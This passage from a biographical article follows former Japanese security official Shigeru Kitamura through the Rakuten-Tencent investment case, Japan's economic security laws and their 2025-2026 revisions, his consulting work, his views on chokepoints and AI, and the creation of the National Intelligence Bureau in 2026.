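Other officials were also taken aback. One told the Nikkei it was "a shock" that Chinese money had entered such an important company "with so little fuss", according to collection.news' *Japan and US to keep a close eye on Rakuten following Tencent*. *Tencent move on Japan's Rakuten to draw Japan, U.S. scrutiny* (Lies and Ando, 2021), citing Kyodo News, reported that the government planned to interview Rakuten regularly and share what it learned with the United States, to prevent customer data from leaking to China. Kitamura was particularly concerned about the American reaction. In 2020 the Trump administration had included Rakuten's mobile company in its "Clean Network", a list of operators it trusted to keep their systems free of Chinese influence.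 He thought Mikitani's assurance might satisfy the Japanese authorities but not Washington.

None of these accounts shows that Tencent broke its conditions or obtained Rakuten's data. The case was embarrassing because an investor could apparently follow the new rules and still avoid the review officials had expected the rules to provide. Sakamaki (2021) reported in *Tencent's investment into Rakuten prompts debate on additional controls for foreign investment* that merger specialists expected pressure for tighter controls.

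The government took four years to narrow the exemption. In February 2025 the Finance Ministry proposed restricting it for investors required by contract or foreign law to help a foreign government gather information, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025). The proposal also limited it for some investments in operators of essential infrastructure. The changes took effect on 19 May 2025. China has had such an intelligence law since 2017, so a buyer like Tencent would now probably have to notify the government before investing.

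A wider review followed because the 2019 amendment required one after five years. An advisory council reported on 7 January 2026, according to CISTEC, and parliament changed the law again. By June the Finance Ministry was preparing detailed rules on indirect purchases and on investors under the influence of foreign governments. It also planned to stop requiring notice for many ordinary software businesses, while keeping the requirement for those that handle large amounts of personal data or work with essential infrastructure. The ministry was still looking for a way to examine risky investments without examining nearly all of them, which had been the purpose of the exemption.

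### Russia, the United States and the Quad

Kitamura visited Russia from 15 to 17 January 2020, according to a chronology by the Public Security Intelligence Agency. He met Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, on the first day and paid a courtesy call on President Vladimir Putin on the second. Putin announced plans to change the constitution on the first day of the visit, and Prime Minister Dmitry Medvedev's government resigned the same day.

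Abe wanted a peace treaty that would settle Japan's claim to four islands north of Hokkaido, which Soviet forces had occupied in 1945. The new Russian constitution, which took effect on 4 July, made this harder because it included a provision against giving up territory. Later that month, Russia's foreign ministry said the treaty talks had nothing to do with drawing a border. Abe and later his successor, Yoshihide Suga, agreed with Putin by telephone to keep talking. Kitamura's visit had given Japan access to Putin and his security chief but brought no visible progress on the islands.

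Japanese counter-intelligence work continued despite the contacts. Nine days after Kitamura met Putin, the Russian embassy complained of an anti-Russian campaign because the Tokyo police wanted to question a senior official and a former employee of Russia's trade mission. The police suspected them of receiving confidential information from a former employee of a large Japanese telecoms company. A Tokyo court convicted the former telecoms employee that July.

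Kitamura gave more of his attention to the United States. His counterpart for most of his term was Robert O'Brien, Trump's national security adviser from 2019 to 2021. The two held similar views of China. In his essay, Kitamura quotes O'Brien's June 2020 declaration that American "passivity and naivety" about China was over, and treats it as evidence that the US government had recognised China's ambitions.

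Both countries then changed leaders within about four months. Suga replaced Abe in September 2020 and kept Kitamura in his post, although Kitamura may have owed his appointment to Abe. As chief cabinet secretary, Suga had worked with Kitamura for years.

Joe Biden succeeded Trump in January 2021. Kitamura writes that his staff concentrated on negotiations with the American National Security Council during the transitions, and that the two sides kept their policies consistent. He does not identify a particular agreement that he secured. Some continuity was likely anyway, since both new leaders supported the alliance and had their own reasons to worry about China.

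The Quad, which consists of Japan, the United States, Australia and India, offers some support for his account. Biden raised it from meetings of foreign ministers to a summit of leaders, first held by video on 12 March 2021. An official photograph shows Kitamura attending with Suga. That same day, Rakuten's board approved the Tencent deal, which Kitamura read about the next morning.

The US Defense Department gave Kitamura its Medal for Distinguished Public Service in January 2020. American Global Strategies says it recognised his "outstanding achievement in strengthening the Japan-U.S. alliance". He had been at the NSS for only four months, so the medal was probably largely for his years at CIRO. It is better evidence of his standing in Washington than the firm's other praise, because the Defense Department awarded it while he was in office and the firm belongs to O'Brien.

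### Retirement

Kitamura retired on 7 July 2021, aged 64, to have surgery on his right hip. He had been in severe pain since the beginning of the year. The English version of his essay gives the year of his retirement as 2020, but the Cabinet Secretariat's record confirms 2021. He had been a civil servant for 41 years and had spent the last nine and a half working for three prime ministers. Akiba succeeded him, and the post returned to the Foreign Ministry.

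## Consulting, government advice and public commentary since 2021

On 2 August 2021, less than four weeks after leaving office, Kitamura became head of Kitamura Economic Security. The Cabinet Secretariat describes the firm's business as researching trends in economic security policy and providing information about them. Two of his former colleagues took more conventional jobs as advisers, Kazuhiro Sugita to the railway company JR Central and the crisis manager Yoshiki Okita to the bank Sumitomo Mitsui.

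Kitamura's clients are Japanese companies. In a promotional feature distributed by Magzter, he tells businesses to build robust supply chains and prepare for governments that use economic measures as weapons. His firm has a partnership with American Global Strategies, the consultancy of his former counterpart Robert O'Brien. He has also held posts with the broadcaster Nippon Television and the Yomiuri newspaper group. His foreign honours include the American defence medal he received in January 2020.

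On 26 January 2022, Takeo Akiba, who had succeeded Kitamura at the NSS, and senior foreign and defence officials consulted him on the new National Security Strategy, according to the government's record of the meeting. They also heard from Kitamura's predecessor, Shotaro Yachi, and Satoshi Morimoto, an adviser to Takushoku University.

### A fund for small technology companies

By mid-2026 Kitamura was also setting up an investment fund, which he described that July at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, in a talk published as *Japan's Role in the Indo-Pacific*. He said that Japan has many small and medium-sized companies with advanced technology, some with total assets of only about ¥10 billion, and that foreign buyers can easily afford them. The fund would give such companies a Japanese owner or shareholder committed to keeping the technology secure.

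He argued for private money on the grounds that the government almost never stops a takeover, and had done so "maybe twice" in 20 years. One intervention came on 22 April 2026, when the industry and finance ministers recommended that an Asian private equity fund halt its purchase of a machine-tool maker, according to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Formal interventions probably understate the government's influence, since a buyer can change or drop a plan when officials start asking questions. But their rarity suggests that a company in trouble cannot count on the state to find it a different buyer.

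Kitamura was seeking investors for the fund from Japan and from allied and like-minded countries, so it is aimed at particular foreign owners rather than foreign capital in general. He did not give the fund's size or name a company it might buy.

### The Economic Security Promotion Act

Kitamura has sat on the government's expert panel on economic security law since November 2021. The panel first met on 26 November and delivered its recommendations on 1 February 2022. Its proposals formed the basis of the Economic Security Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May. A biography published by the Hoover Institution (2026), a research centre at Stanford University, says that he "helped draft" the Act. That is fair if it means that he advised on the contents, though he was one of many advisers. The panel had 19 members by January 2026, including law professors, business leaders and at least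 one former university vice-president.

The Act has four parts, and the panel's January 2026 recommendations include figures for each.

The part on critical supplies lets the government designate goods that Japan needs and could lose access to, then subsidise companies that produce or stockpile them or develop substitutes. By the end of 2025, the government had designated 16, including semiconductors, fertiliser, antibiotics, drones and rocket parts. Ministers had approved 135 company plans, with subsidies of up to ¥1.44 trillion. If companies still cannot maintain the supply, the state can acquire a factory and pay a private firm to run it.

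The infrastructure rules are meant to stop a foreign power from disrupting essential services through equipment or contractors. Operators must notify the government before they install important equipment or outsource its maintenance, and ministers can order changes. The rules covered 257 operators in 15 sectors by July 2025. Ministries received 972 notifications in the first ten and a half months.

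The Act funds research on advanced technology and provides for councils in which officials work alongside the researchers. The main programme has a budget of ¥500 billion and covers 51 technologies.

The last part deals with secret patents. Patent offices normally publish applications, which would reveal a sensitive invention. The Act lets the government withhold publication and restrict applications abroad, while preserving the inventor's claim to a patent. Officials had carried out 90 security reviews by the end of March 2025.

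Most of these numbers measure activity, and it is harder to tell how much safer Japan has become. In October 2025 the government found that more than half of the designated supplies were on course to meet their targets, but it was assessing its own programme.

### The 2026 revision

In February 2026 the government planned to amend the Act to support projects abroad, such as seaports, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Promote Economic Security-Linked Biz Projects Abroad* (2026). Parliament had already amended the Act in 2024, adding port transport to the infrastructure rules after a cyberattack on the port of Nagoya, although Jiji called the 2026 revision the first. The 2026 bill was much broader, and Kitamura said at Hudson that parliament had passed it the previous month.

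The panel had recommended extending the supply rules from goods to the services needed to use them. The clearest case was undersea cables, because Japan could have plenty of cable and still lose its connections if it depended on foreign ships to lay it. The panel also wanted to bring medical services under the infrastructure rules, create a think tank on economic security inside an existing government research institute, and set up councils where officials could share sensitive information with companies. Kitamura singled out the support for overseas business, which expands the role of the state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation, mainly for projects in developing countries.

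He attended the panel's online session about the revision on 27 November 2025 and another about the planned think tank on 3 July 2026. The published summaries do not attribute comments to individuals, so they do not show what he argued for or whether he changed anything.

In November one panel member feared that spreading research money across more funding bodies would dilute it, when the usual principle is to protect a few technologies very well. Another thought companies would stay away from the new councils for fear of breaking competition law. In July members worried that the think tank would become another government office, staffed by former officials and academics, and one noted that some businesspeople distrusted the idea.

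### From "data is the nation" to chokepoints

Kitamura distinguished three aspects of economic security in the essay he published in September 2021, two months after retiring. A state can use economic measures to pressure others, as China did when it cut off rare earths in 2010. It can defend its own technology through export controls and checks on foreign investors. It can also work with other countries to maintain a free and open economic system based on common rules.

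Kitamura considers data the most important issue. He argues that the leading power of the twentieth century controlled oil from the field to the refinery, with steel as the foundation, and that the leading power of the twenty-first will control data, so "data is the nation" has replaced "iron is the nation". By control of data he means control of the whole chain of equipment: data centres to store it, submarine cables and mobile networks to carry it, AI and quantum computers to analyse it, and the semiconductors inside all of them.

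The comparison of data to oil explains why Kitamura cares about so many different industries, but it is inexact because many companies and states can hold copies of the same data, while only one buyer can burn a barrel of oil. Controlling the machines and cables is more like controlling oil than owning the data is, and his later argument shifted toward controlling them.

Semiconductors were his main example of Japanese decline. Japanese companies' share of world sales had fallen from 50.3% in 1988 to 10.0% in 2019. He proposed a joint-venture factory in Japan with a large foreign contract manufacturer. The Taiwanese company TSMC later set up in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, and at Hudson he described this as a revolutionary change in industrial policy that had also strengthened ties with Taiwan.

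By 2026 Kitamura was speaking of "functional chokepoints", things that many countries need and few can supply, such as advanced chip-making machines, critical minerals, submarine cables and energy transport. He argued that spheres of influence now depend on controlling these as well as territory, and that such control "translates directly into military superiority". The military claim goes too far, because China's rare-earth ban hurt Japanese manufacturers but did not by itself give China a stronger navy. His own account of the aftermath supports a more modest claim, that chokepoints give a state leverage that fades very slowly. He said Japan had been looking for other suppliers ever since the ban, and "it's not enough".

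Japan controls chokepoints of its own, particularly in chip-making equipment and precision machinery. Kitamura wants Japan to build these into American plans so thoroughly that the United States needs Japan as much as Japan needs the alliance. He calls this "offset", and gives joint work on semiconductors and a missile interceptor as examples. He made a related case in South Korea in June. *Seoul-Tokyo economic security ties to deepen as NK-Russia axis grows* (Park, 2026) quotes him welcoming shared supply chains in energy and critical minerals.

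Kitamura's most specific proposal is to coordinate export controls through a small group of countries that have both the technology and the will to restrict it. His model is the cooperation between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, which together make most of the machines needed for advanced chips. The main international forum for controlling military and dual-use goods is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which works by consensus and includes Russia. Kitamura said it "doesn't work very well".

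A small group can act faster, but its controls work only while outsiders cannot make the same goods, and they give the target a strong reason to learn how. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the third aspect in his 2021 essay, the open system with common rules. Kitamura answers that free trade should remain the norm and controls the exception. That answer becomes less convincing as governments make more exceptions.

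Asked about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, Kitamura said that Japan's forces would respond if the situation met the conditions in Japanese law, but declined to be more precise. He also denied that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had gone further on Taiwan than her predecessors, but acknowledged that her remarks in parliament had had serious consequences.

### The costs to business and research

In an interview at Hudson, former Taiwanese legislator Jason Hsu asked Kitamura how Japan could restrict sales to China without hurting the equipment makers for whom China is a big market. Kitamura replied that protecting advanced technology was important, then described Japan's new investment rules. He did not estimate what the companies would lose or propose compensating them.

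Japanese companies asked the government to limit the 2022 Act to critical items before it passed, according to an article published by the University of Tokyo, which credits careful consultation with business for the law's success. Few companies seem to have opposed having a law.

The panel showed similar caution about data, the subject Kitamura had put first in 2021. It agreed that genetic, medical, financial and location data could help a foreign state put pressure on individuals. But it noted that Japan promotes the free international flow of data, and warned against rules that would discourage companies from using data or building data centres. It recommended further study of the issue, whereas it had proposed legislation on other subjects.

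In his essay, Kitamura calls for thorough background checks on students and researchers coming to Japan. He accuses the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scholars, of a double standard because it declared in 2017 that universities should not do military research, yet some of its officials reportedly had links with Chinese universities that serve the army. He names no technology that leaked this way. His better argument is that the United States was tightening its own rules and might shut Japan out of joint research if Japan did nothing. The burden of checks would then have to be weighed against the loss of American partners.

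Kitamura concedes that the public may see such policies as "state coercion", and blames misunderstanding. The Toshiba case, which he has in mind, is harder to dismiss as a misunderstanding. In June 2021 investigators, citing detailed emails, reported that the company and the industry ministry had together put undue pressure on a foreign shareholder before a vote. Kitamura replies that a ministry may properly advise a company whose work bears on national security. That justifies the ministry's interest in Toshiba, but does not settle whether it went too far in dealing with the shareholder.

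In his 2021 essay, Kitamura also recommended studying the US government's power to intervene after a deal has closed. The 2026 revision of the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act gives Japanese ministers a similar power, including the power to order an investor to sell shares. It also creates a committee through which they consult other agencies. The revision brought Japanese law closer to his position, and laws in several other countries changed in the same direction, but this does not show that he influenced the revision.

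### AI and American cloud companies

Kitamura treats AI mainly as a security tool and an industry in which Japan is behind. At Hudson he called information operations the most critical intelligence threat from China and other adversaries, and said that AI now does much of the work people once did. He said Japan would have to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to counter cyberattacks by other AI agents, and thought the same was probably true of disinformation. The two problems differ, however, because a defender can often confirm that a program has broken into a network, while deciding what counts as disinformation involves political judgement.

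He put Japan's AI investment at a hundredth of America's and a tenth of both China's and the European Union's. He gave no year or source and did not say whether he meant private investment, public spending or both, so the ratios are best taken as rough orders of magnitude. Because of this gap, he was cautious about a "sovereign" Japanese cloud. He noted that four of the five companies providing the government's cloud services are American, and said Japan has to face that reality. He still wanted Japanese technology to protect confidential information, but admitted that he had no concrete picture of a sovereign system. In 2021, after the Line affair, he had wanted companies to bring their data back to Japan. The two positions are compatible because an American company can store data in Japan, but storing it there does not make Japan independent of American providers.

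### The National Intelligence Bureau

On 27 May 2026 parliament approved the central intelligence body that Kitamura had long thought Japan should have. It opened on 31 July, according to Forecast International's *Japan's Intelligence Community Enters a New Era* (2026). The law created a National Intelligence Council, chaired by the prime minister, to direct intelligence work. The National Intelligence Bureau serves as its secretariat, according to The Strategist's *Australia should welcome Japan's intelligence restructure* (2026). Jiji Press reports that the bureau has 700 staff.

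The prime minister's role as chair and the higher rank of the bureau's head address two weaknesses that Kitamura encountered as Director. *Re-Establishing Japan's Intelligence Capability*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, presents wider sources of information as a way to weaken the rivalry between ministries. MP-IDSA's *History and Future of Japan's Landmark Intelligence Reforms* predicts less duplication and fuller assessments. Yeung and Asada report in *Japan is launching its first centralized intelligence agency since WWII* that supporters also cite Japan's reputation as a "paradise for spies". Because a coordinating body does not itself catch spies, that reputation supports stronger counter-espionage more than it supports creating such a body.

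Opponents feared that the government would use the bureau against its own citizens. Akahata, the Communist Party's newspaper, warned in May of illegal surveillance and attempts to manipulate public opinion. Takaichi promised that the government would not "needlessly" violate people's privacy, but her critics asked whether it would violate privacy when it found that useful. According to RUSI, committees in both houses passed a resolution on protecting privacy, but such resolutions are not legally binding. MP-IDSA, which broadly favours the reform, also cites Japan's pre-war intelligence organisations in arguing for strong safeguards against political misuse.

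Politicians from both the ruling and opposition parties reportedly insisted that the top job should not be reserved for any one ministry or agency. It still went to another police official, Kazuya Hara, although he had an obvious practical claim to it as the serving Director of Cabinet Intelligence.

The magazine FACTA claimed in its July 2026 issue that Kitamura had supplied the theory for the reform and steered it from behind the scenes. It noted that the bill had become law only two and a half months after the cabinet approved it. FACTA was hostile to the reform and called the process secretive, with its conclusion fixed in advance.

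The claim is plausible, because Kitamura had the contacts and had publicly favoured such a bureau, but it remains uncorroborated. Bungei Shunju ran a headline that autumn about bargaining with a "big-name" former official over the bureau, but the headline did not name him, and he could just as well be a diplomat. When Hsu asked him at Hudson about the reform, Kitamura talked about AI and information operations and neither claimed nor denied a part in it.

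The speed also has a simpler explanation. Takaichi had made the reform a centrepiece of her government, and her coalition had agreed on a programme of intelligence reforms, including legislation against espionage, by November 2025, when JIIA's *Strengthening Intelligence as a Component of Japan's National Power* (2025) discussed it. With that agreement in place, she did not need a retired official to push the bill through, though she may well have wanted his advice on its contents.

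Japan had not yet passed the planned espionage law at the end of 2026. FACTA expected a bill in the 2027 parliamentary session, reported that the police were leading the work, and linked the law to the failed Okawara Kakohki prosecution. When the government briefed reporters on its expert panel on intelligence on 26 October, all four officials on the platform came from the police, which annoyed other ministries. It is unclear whether Kitamura sits on the panel.
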